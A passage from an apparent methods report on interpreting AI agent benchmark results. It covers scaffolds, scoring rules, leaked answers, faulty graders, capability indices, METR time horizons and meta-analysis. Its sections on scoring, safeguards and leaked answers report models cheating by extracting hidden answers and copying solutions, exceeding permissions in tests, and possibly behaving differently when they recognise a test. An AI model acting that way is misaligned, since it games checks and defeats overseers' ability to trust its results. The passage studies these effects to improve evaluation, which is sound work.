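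A reviewer could not substitute one score for the other even if both ranked the models in exactly the same order, because a ranking doesn't show how high the scores are. For facts about whether a rule permits an action, Mistral and GLM had almost the same sensitivity in the judgement format, at 86.7 and 87.2 points. In the open format, Mistral scored 78.7 and GLM scored 4.4. A reviewer with only the judgement scores would have considered the two models equally safe.

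A judgement score can still serve as a rough upper limit for models like these, because sensitivity was lower in the open format than in judgement in all 24 combinations. This limit may not hold for longer tasks, since Chen and colleagues recorded only the first action, and a longer task gives a model more chances to notice a problem and to cause one.

Small changes in how the choice was presented also affected sensitivity. Presenting it as a checkpoint, where the model only had to make a decision, raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Allowing the model only to take the proposed action or stop raised sensitivity by 20.4 points for DeepSeek but lowered it by 6.3 points for Gemma.

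### Scoring rule

An evaluator can also get very different results from the same runs. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
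|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The answer to the 40-hour question appears to be no under the first estimate and yes under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of what the model can do.

Counting cheating attempts as failures is METR's usual method and probably gives the best cautious estimate, since a customer who wants working software wouldn't accept a copied answer. But it assumes the model couldn't do any task on which it cheated, when the model might have completed some of them honestly. Leaving out the attempts avoids that assumption but leaves METR without data on several informative long tasks, which a reviewer of this question needs most. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model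 cheats, so the gap between the three estimates could change with the setup.

Scoring software can make a similar difference. An early version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. Gringras later switched to a language-model judge and found that the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The analysis after scoring also matters, though usually less. METR found that reasonable alternatives to the curve it fits reduce recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%.

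### Inference budget

The inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use while it works. With the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across the six effort settings. The budget affected scores much more with the first scaffold than with the second, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. A reviewer therefore can't measure the effects of scaffold and budget separately and add them together.

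The cost of a run also does not reliably rise with the effort setting. With the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort. It also scored twice as high as the run at low effort. Presumably a model that thinks less before each move often needs more moves.

A developer may also report a score obtained with a budget that customers can't buy. The Next Web reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the ExploitBench test from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra's launch. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, and the company told *Fortune* that it was looking into reversing the change. The 40-hour question is about publicly available agents, so a reviewer answering it should prefer scores like the 5.5%.

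METR limits both tokens and time, but checks after the runs whether the agent had enough tokens. That makes it easier to tell whether the agent failed because it ran out of tokens.

### Safeguards and recognition of the test

Developers often test a model without the safeguards that customers will encounter. This can raise its score on tasks the safeguards would block and make it look less safe than the released product. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. These results compare two different models, so measuring the effect of the safeguards would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without them. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it called "railfree", which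 would presumably make that comparison possible.

The result may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. A model that suspects this might behave more carefully than usual, or look for the scoring program and try to exploit it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, but didn't estimate how much this changed the results. Evaluators could measure the effect by giving the model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

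This possibility makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Astra's 0% alone can't show whether the model respects limits or recognised the kind of test it was taking.

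### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems that programmers have already solved in public software projects, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem description.

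GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software used in the task. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 percentage points to the model's score. Memory may also have helped with easier tasks, so the full effect could be larger.

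Measuring how much a model gained from a leak is harder than showing that there was one. One method is to compare scores on public and private tasks. When METR left out its public tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Although this could suggest leaked answers, METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a time horizon. Almost all the difference came from a few public optimisation tasks, and the model is also good at other tasks of that kind. Anthropic also told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks. For other models, leaving out these tasks generally changed the horizon by no more than 10%.

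Models can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, from its rankings after it found models copying solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026) reports second-hand that in an experiment by Cursor, which makes programming tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to those histories and restricted internet use.

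Cursor reportedly also found that the model had looked up the solution in 63% of its successes. Those successes make up about 55 points of the original score, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14 points. If both figures are right, the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. A model that cheated on a task may therefore have been able to do it honestly.

### Faulty graders

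OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found problems in the tests that decide whether a solution is correct. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description had not mentioned.

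The 59.4% applies only to those difficult tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model without leaked answers that solved all but those 82 would score about 84%, not far above the best result at the time, 80.9%. Strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a believable score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

The audit was also more likely to find strict tests than lenient ones, because it covered tasks that a model often failed. A test that accepts bad work would rarely cause failures.

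OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found both kinds of fault. In one review, AI agents examined the 731 public tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 27.4% as broken. In a separate review, engineers classified 34.1% as broken. Lenient tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the first review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

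By then, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agents' review left only 531 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It could have submitted incomplete work that still passed the tests, guessed what the tests required, or known the original solution. None of these would necessarily help it satisfy the person who commissioned a 40-hour project. That person might also accept good work that fails an overly strict test, so a reviewer should check which kind of fault a benchmark has before deciding that its scores are too high.

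### Direction and size of each effect

If the direction of an effect varies between models, as it does for scaffolds and sycophancy, a result from a different setup can't serve as an upper or lower limit, so the reviewer needs a test of the same model in the target setup.

The table gives the largest effect measured above for each feature. These effects come from different tests and use different units, so comparing them doesn't show which features matter most. The last column is tentative because it relies on the earlier audits of AI reporting and a few individual cases.

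| Feature | Usual direction | Largest measured effect | Do reports normally disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Higher capability scores with features built for the model; either way for safety | 80 points: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort | Often by name, less often in detail |
| Response format | Models look safer in judgement than in action; answer options can raise or lower scores | 83 points: GLM's sensitivity to rules, judgement against open action | Usually clear from the benchmark |
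| Scoring rule | Higher if cheating counts as success | From 11.3 to over 270 hours: GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | The metric usually; the treatment of cheating varies |
| Inference budget | Usually higher with more reasoning, with exceptions | 45 points: GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, low against maximum effort | Rarely for agents |
| Safeguards | Without them, higher scores on restricted tasks and more unsafe behaviour | No size: the 48% and 0% come from different models | Sometimes |
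| Recognition of the test | Uncertain | No size: METR observed it without measuring its effect | Sometimes, as an observation |
| Leaked answers | Higher | 14 points: Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, from a second-hand account | Often only in later audits |
| Faulty graders | Lower if tests are too strict, higher if too lenient | Effect on scores unknown; up to 34% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken | Often only in later audits |

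## Putting results from different benchmarks on one scale

Two reports on long software tasks often test different agents on different benchmarks. A reviewer can still compare the agents if something links the benchmarks, usually a model tested on both. Medical reviewers use the same idea to compare drugs that nobody has tested against each other.

### Comparing two treatments through a third

Suppose some trials compared drug A with drug C, others compared drug B with drug C, and none compared A with B. A reviewer can still estimate the difference between A and B by subtracting one result from the other. If A beats C by 1.2 points on a symptom scale and B beats C by 0.7 points, A should beat B by 0.5 points.

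This estimate is less certain than either of the results it combines, because their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add. With standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, the variance of the difference is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so its standard error is 0.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.5. The trials show clearly that A is better than C, but leave open whether A is better than B.

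The subtraction also assumes that the two sets of trials are alike in their moderators, the factors that change the size of a drug's effect. If the trials of A enrolled milder cases, and A works best in mild cases, its lead over C would be smaller among the patients in the trials of B. Differences that add the same amount to both drugs' results in a trial don't bias the comparison, because they cancel out.

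The same assumption is harder to defend for AI. Suppose one report finds that model A scores 12 points higher than model C, and another, using a different scaffold, finds that model B scores 7 points higher than C. If switching to the second scaffold changes B's and C's scores equally, A leads B by 5 points. But in Gringras's tests of sycophancy, a single scaffold made one model do worse and another do better, so subtracting one model's score from the other's would not have removed the scaffold's effect.

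If the two reports also use different benchmarks, their results shouldn't be compared in percentage points, because a 12-point lead on one benchmark may represent a much bigger difference in ability than a 12-point lead on another.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, provides a common unit. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains it with the example of 200 students taking a 50-question maths exam. The percentage a student gets right depends on which questions are on the exam, so the method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to jointly estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty.

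With AI benchmarks, the models are the students, and analysts often treat a whole benchmark as one question. The usual equation is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more units of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

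For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model L takes both and scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The first score implies L has a capability of 2. The second implies the hard benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit above L's capability, so it is 3. Model Y takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%, which implies a capability of 1. Model Z takes only the hard one and scores 50%, which implies a capability of 3. Z is therefore 2 units ahead of Y, although they never took the same benchmark.

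L plays the same role as drug C. If L's developer had trained it heavily on problems like those in the hard benchmark, that benchmark would seem easier than it is, and Z would seem weaker than it is. Using several linking models reduces this distortion, unless their developers all have the same training habits. In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the hard benchmark's slope, which takes at least two linking models.

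### The Rosetta Stone paper and Epoch's index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores a complete table would have. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer so that the remaining models would provide enough links between benchmarks.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else relative to it. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

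The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new scores come out, uses the same equation with different units. Its scale is anchored by two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. Each model now has a 90% interval, but this covers only the uncertainty in its position relative to the two anchors, which have no uncertainty because their values are fixed. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value, because it is hard to tell from scores near 0% or 100% how far the model's ability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

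*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, would let us estimate a model's index value to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would narrow it only to within about 4 points.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale predicts METR's time horizons, which they had not used to build it. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models with a known horizon and checked it on the rest. Scores on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified consists of software tasks, as do many of METR's tests, but it predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have.

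By their formula, a model needs a capability of about 3.35 to have a 40-hour horizon. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 and adding 0.55 units a year, the best models would reach that level around November 2026. But the models used to fit the formula had horizons of a few hours at most, so applying it to 40 hours is an extrapolation. An error of 0.2 units in capability would also double or halve the predicted horizon, and the ten best models in the paper were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

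### What a single scale hides

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Their scale predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern in the main dimensions of benchmark results. One dimension was much larger than the rest. A second, only borderline significant, separated models that, like Claude, are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and maths from models with the opposite profile. The 40-hour question is about agentic work, so a reviewer who relied only on the overall index would probably underrate a model with Claude's profile. Epoch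 AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

High correlations between benchmarks can make this problem look smaller than it is. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between those in different categories, so a maths test seems to predict a coding test at least as well as it predicts another maths test. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A benchmark with several years of results can therefore correlate strongly with others even if it ranks today's best models quite differently.

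People's scores are the clearest example of results that don't fit on one scale. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore scores each model and each group of people on four abilities: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and answering the questions in older benchmarks. This method predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

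The extra abilities require more data, and only 6% of the possible scores were available. The lab therefore had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a series usually improve. Even with these assumptions, ten runs of the analysis produced two different placements of the human groups. In six runs, the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist at agentic work around August 2026 and would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. In the other four, they were about to pass every human group. Both placements fit the scores equally well, and the human results for agentic work come from only a handful of measurements.

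The size of a gap on the index also depends partly on the equation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost twice as much, without adding any new data.

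Two indices with the same name may not share a scale. Anthropic built its own version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party page about the organisation, the internal and public data have too few links for the two versions' values to be comparable. This is another reason for caution about Todd's estimate of task lengths from Anthropic's index, since a conversion fitted to Epoch's values may not work for Anthropic's.

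### Time horizons from nine benchmarks

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index because its unit is human working time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, most of which were not designed for this purpose. METR needed only public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

Its model resembles item response theory, with difficulty replaced by the logarithm of the task's length:

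chance of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β is the slope. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e<sup>β</sup>. With a slope of 0.6, for example, the multiplier is about 1.8, so an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for the chance of guessing correctly.

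The equation treats every doubling as equally hard, which Fithian's reanalysis suggests is only roughly true.

METR used the equation to estimate both the horizon and the slope when a benchmark had results for individual tasks or for several levels of difficulty. It excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because task length was too weakly related to success. A single overall score isn't enough to determine both numbers, so when a benchmark had only that, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the approximate average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

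The task lengths were often rough. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, timed himself on problems from the MATH benchmark and got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, his typical times when he was preparing for job interviews. For a mock version of the AIME exam, METR divided the three hours that students get among the 15 questions, assuming the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates for an engineer who already knows the code base, the same kind of engineer as in the 40-hour question.

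The table gives METR's results by domain.

| Domain | Main benchmarks | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths and programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
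| Self-driving | Records of Tesla's driving software | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

Some of the gap in computer use may come from poor tools. OSWorld reports that more than 75% of sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which a better interface might fix. METR notes that this might not explain the similarly poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the text of the page.

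The self-driving figure comes from how far Tesla's software usually drives before a person takes over. METR converted the distance into time and treated an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. Drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work, which would overstate the horizon. They also decide when to take over, so the figure reflects their caution as well as the software's ability.

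The study covers few kinds of work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

### Checking the assumed slope

METR tested its shortcut on benchmarks where it had more detailed data. On its own tasks, horizons calculated from overall scores alone were within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%. This is reassuring, but the assumed slope came from those same tasks.

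LiveCodeBench was a better test of the shortcut, because its real slope is much higher than 0.6. The shortcut made progress on LiveCodeBench look faster than it was. Because OpenAI's o4-mini scored high, the shortcut gave it a far longer time horizon than METR got from the separate easy, medium and hard results.

On GPQA Diamond, the slope was lower for the best models, so the shortcut should have made their estimated horizons too short and progress look too slow. METR's account of this check is confusing, because METR calls the two cases opposites but describes the shortcut as giving faster growth in both. The approximate trend for AIME was also too steep, probably because some models from early 2024 were missing. These checks suggest that a reviewer can use the shortcut to roughly estimate the horizon on tasks like METR's, but should not rely on it to compare growth between benchmarks.

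### Video length and the price of a task

Video-MME shows why METR needed an exclusion rule. The benchmark asks questions about videos of different lengths, and longer videos seem like they should be harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which is a slope of roughly 0.15. Extending the trend until the model fails half the time gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, although no video in the benchmark was nearly that long.

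METR tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. The success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that length, and the interval ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so it included no effect. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. A long software project usually does have more steps at which the agent can fail.

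SWE-Lancer was a more surprising failure. It consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and higher-paying jobs should usually take an engineer longer. Yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price. A main contributor to the original time horizon paper wrote in a later METR note that he still didn't know why. METR therefore recommends reporting the plain percentage, or the share of the money that a model earns, instead of a "task value horizon".

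This matters for the 40-hour question because SWE-Lancer is closer to paid work than most coding benchmarks. Price may be a poor predictor of working time, or the length of a real job may not reliably indicate how hard it is for a model. If the second is true, a reviewer can't safely use the horizon equation to extrapolate from four-hour jobs to a week's work.

### Extrapolating beyond the longest task

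A simple example shows how much the implied horizon depends on the slope. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 15, 60 and 240 minutes, and a reviewer knows only an agent's overall score. For each of three slopes, the table gives the horizons that METR's equation implies for two scores, and the score that would imply a 40-hour horizon.

| Assumed slope | Horizon for a score of 60% | Horizon for a score of 90% | Score that implies 40 hours |
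|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93 minutes | 7 hours | 99% |
| 0.6 | 107 minutes | 19 hours | 94% |
| 0.3 | 162 minutes | 200 hours | 82% |

A score of 60% gives a usable estimate of the horizon whichever slope is right, because the horizon is within the range of task lengths. The longest estimate is less than twice the shortest. With a score of 90%, every estimate is beyond the longest task and depends on how quickly the reviewer assumes success declines beyond that length, so the longest estimate is nearly 30 times the shortest.

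Faulty tasks make this worse. If 6% of the tasks have graders that reject correct work, a perfect agent can't score above 94%. A reviewer using a slope of 0.6 would then estimate the agent's horizon at 40 hours, however long it really was.

Separate scores for each task length would help, but only with many tasks at each length. An agent with an overall score of 90% should pass about 74% of the four-hour tasks if the slope is 1.2, 79% if it is 0.6, and 84% if it is 0.3. With 50 tasks of that length, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the reviewer still couldn't tell which slope was right.

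If the estimated horizon is longer than the longest task, the reviewer should record the score, the longest task's length and the range of horizons under several slopes. A single estimate such as 19 hours would suggest that somebody had tested the agent on tasks of about that length. For a question about a 40-hour project, even a few results on tasks of 30 to 50 hours would be more informative than hundreds on tasks of up to four hours.

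### What METR has since revised

METR's own suite had this problem as models improved. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of these changes came from the different tasks and from chance. Because old models moved down and new ones moved up, progress looked faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. By February, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best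 models had nearly exhausted this suite too.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, as in the toy case. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The slope of 0.6 in the July 2025 study probably came from curves with the same mistake, so it may be slightly too low.

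Even after the correction, a model's failures on short tasks can make it look better at long ones. METR showed this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which predicted results on left-out groups of tasks better than giving each model its own. This supports using a shared slope within one suite but not applying that slope to another suite, as LiveCodeBench shows.

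Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR tentatively estimates that correcting for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

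None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, so any longer horizon estimated from that suite is an extrapolation, including the 71-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's November update has longer tasks, so its estimates should depend less on the shape of the fitted curve, if METR had better evidence of how long those tasks take people.

### Predicting one benchmark from another

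A reviewer may also want to predict a missing score directly, without a common scale. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, studied this with public scores for 34 models from 10 developers on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. The correlation was 0.72, and the fitted formula was:

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

Amin then left out one developer at a time, fitted the formula to all the others, and predicted the omitted developer's GPQA scores. A reviewer is in a similar position when a new developer has published results on one benchmark but not another. Across the four developers with enough models to test, the predictions were off by an average of 9.2 percentage points, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic.

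Most of the models had fairly similar GPQA scores, so even a simple guess would have come close to the formula's 9-point error. Guessing the other developers' average GPQA score every time, without using the coding scores, would have missed by about 10.5 points. For DeepSeek, this guess would have been more accurate than the formula, with an average error of about 7 points instead of 10.6. With a correlation of 0.72, the formula therefore improved predictions for an unfamiliar developer by little more than a point on average.

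Amin also reports that five models released after the main data set all fell within the formula's 95% prediction interval, but that interval extends 16.2 points on either side of the prediction. For a model with a coding score of 80%, it runs from about 71% to 104%, so a strong new model was very likely to fall within it. One of the five, GLM-5.1, has the same two scores in the paper as its predecessor, GLM-5, which was in the main data set. That may be a coincidence or a copying error, but either way GLM-5.1 adds little as a test of the formula.

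Developers reported most of the scores, and the setups varied. GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% on GPQA with its standard settings and 92.0% with more reasoning, a difference almost as large as the average prediction error. The paper lists the same coding score for both settings, so the formula couldn't have predicted the difference.

A reviewer who fills a gap in this way should run the same leave-one-developer-out test and compare the formula's error with the error of a simple guess. If the formula does little better, it makes more sense to leave the cell empty, because a later reader might mistake a predicted score for a measurement.

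## Pooling results, or summarising them without pooling

A reviewer can easily average ten results that measure roughly the same thing in the same unit, such as the success rates of ten agents on long software tasks, but it is harder to say what the average describes and how much independent evidence supports it. If the results measure different things, the reviewer needs another way to summarise them. The most obvious way is to count how many were statistically significant, but this is misleading.

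### The random-effects model

The simplest meta-analysis uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true value and that results differ only by chance. That assumption is rarely plausible for AI evaluations, which differ in their systems, tasks and scaffolds. A random-effects model instead assumes that each study has its own true value, drawn from a common distribution with mean μ and variance τ², known as the between-study variance (Villner and Bottai, 2025, *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*).

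To estimate τ², the between-study variance, the analyst compares the observed variance of the results with the variance expected from chance. If ten success rates each have a standard error of 5 percentage points, chance should produce a variance of about 25. If their observed variance is 125, the other 100 is between-study variance, and τ is 10 points.

A random-effects model gives each result a weight of 1/(*s*² + τ²), where *s* is the result's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true results across studies. Under the fixed-effect model, a result with a standard error of 2 points counts 25 times as much as one with a standard error of 10. If τ is 10 points, it counts less than twice as much. Running an agent on more tasks makes its score more precise, but doesn't make that agent or benchmark more typical of the rest.

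Villner and Bottai point out that when studies differ in many ways, the pooled mean describes only the central tendency of the existing research, not the effect in any particular setting. For AI, that means an average over the tests people chose to run, which are disproportionately cheap and easy to score.

Hierarchical models deal with part of this problem by sorting the studies into groups and estimating a mean for each. In one application, some studies were of people and others of animals, so the overall mean described neither. An average of multiple-choice tests and week-long projects would be just as hard to use. The group means are more useful, but the model pulls them towards each other because it assumes that nobody could have predicted how the groups would differ. A reviewer who already expects agents to do worse on long projects shouldn't let results from short tasks raise the estimate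 for long ones.

### What a new system would show

Someone deciding whether to use a new agent wants to know how that agent will do, and the confidence interval of the mean doesn't answer this. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* describes the interval as an index of precision, which shows how well the analyst has estimated the average but not how much individual results vary around it. The prediction interval covers both kinds of uncertainty. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula:

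mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the mean, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. It is about 2.3 for ten studies and about 2 for forty.

Suppose the ten agents above have an average success rate of 55%, with a confidence interval of 48% to 62% and a prediction interval of 31% to 79%. With forty agents, the confidence interval narrows to 52–58%, so the average is almost certainly above the 50% threshold in the 40-hour question. But the prediction interval still runs from 34% to 76%, because adding studies doesn't make the agents more alike. About three in ten new agents would have a true success rate below 50%. That proportion is probably the most useful figure to report to someone choosing an agent.

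Another statistic, I², is the share of the observed variance that chance doesn't explain. Reviewers often misreport it as a measure of how much the true values vary. In this example I² is 80%, but it would rise to 94% if every evaluator used four times as many tasks, even though the agents would differ as much as before.

How much variation matters depends on the decision. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether the results fall on opposite sides of the relevant threshold. For the 50% requirement, a 30-point gap between success rates matters if the rates are 35% and 65%, because only one meets it, but not if they are 60% and 90%, because both do.

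The prediction interval needs enough studies to estimate τ. Villner and Bottai cite a finding that 75% of random-effects meta-analyses in Cochrane, a large collection of medical reviews, included fewer than five studies. With three studies, the multiplier is 12.7, and the interval in this example would cover every possible success rate.

A prediction from a random-effects meta-analysis applies only to a new case similar enough to the old ones to have qualified for the analysis, as *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* explains. This is a serious limitation for AI, because new systems are usually better than old ones. A reviewer can use meta-regression, which relates the results to features of the studies, to estimate the trend by release date and base the prediction on it. The prediction also depends on that trend continuing.

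### Results that share their errors

The formulas above assume that each result's error is independent of the others. If five results come from one developer's models on one benchmark, a faulty grader or an unusually good scaffold could push all five in the same direction. The effective number of independent results is:

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Clustered results carry the information of *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent results, where *n* is the number of results, *m* is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Ten results in two clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.8, carry the information of 10/4.2, or about 2.4 independent results. An analyst who treats them as ten independent results will report a standard error about half as large as it should be. Adding more results to the same clusters hardly helps, because at this correlation a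 cluster of any size carries the information of at most 1.25 independent results. This problem remains after the reviewer has removed duplicate records.

AI results usually cluster by developer, model family or benchmark. These clusters overlap, since a score for an Anthropic model on SWE-bench Verified shares some sources of error with Anthropic's other scores and different ones with all other scores on that benchmark. A multilevel model can include a separate variance for each kind of cluster. Robust variance estimation instead estimates the uncertainty from how much whole clusters depart from the average, so the analyst doesn't need to know the correlation. Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters, and two is too few.

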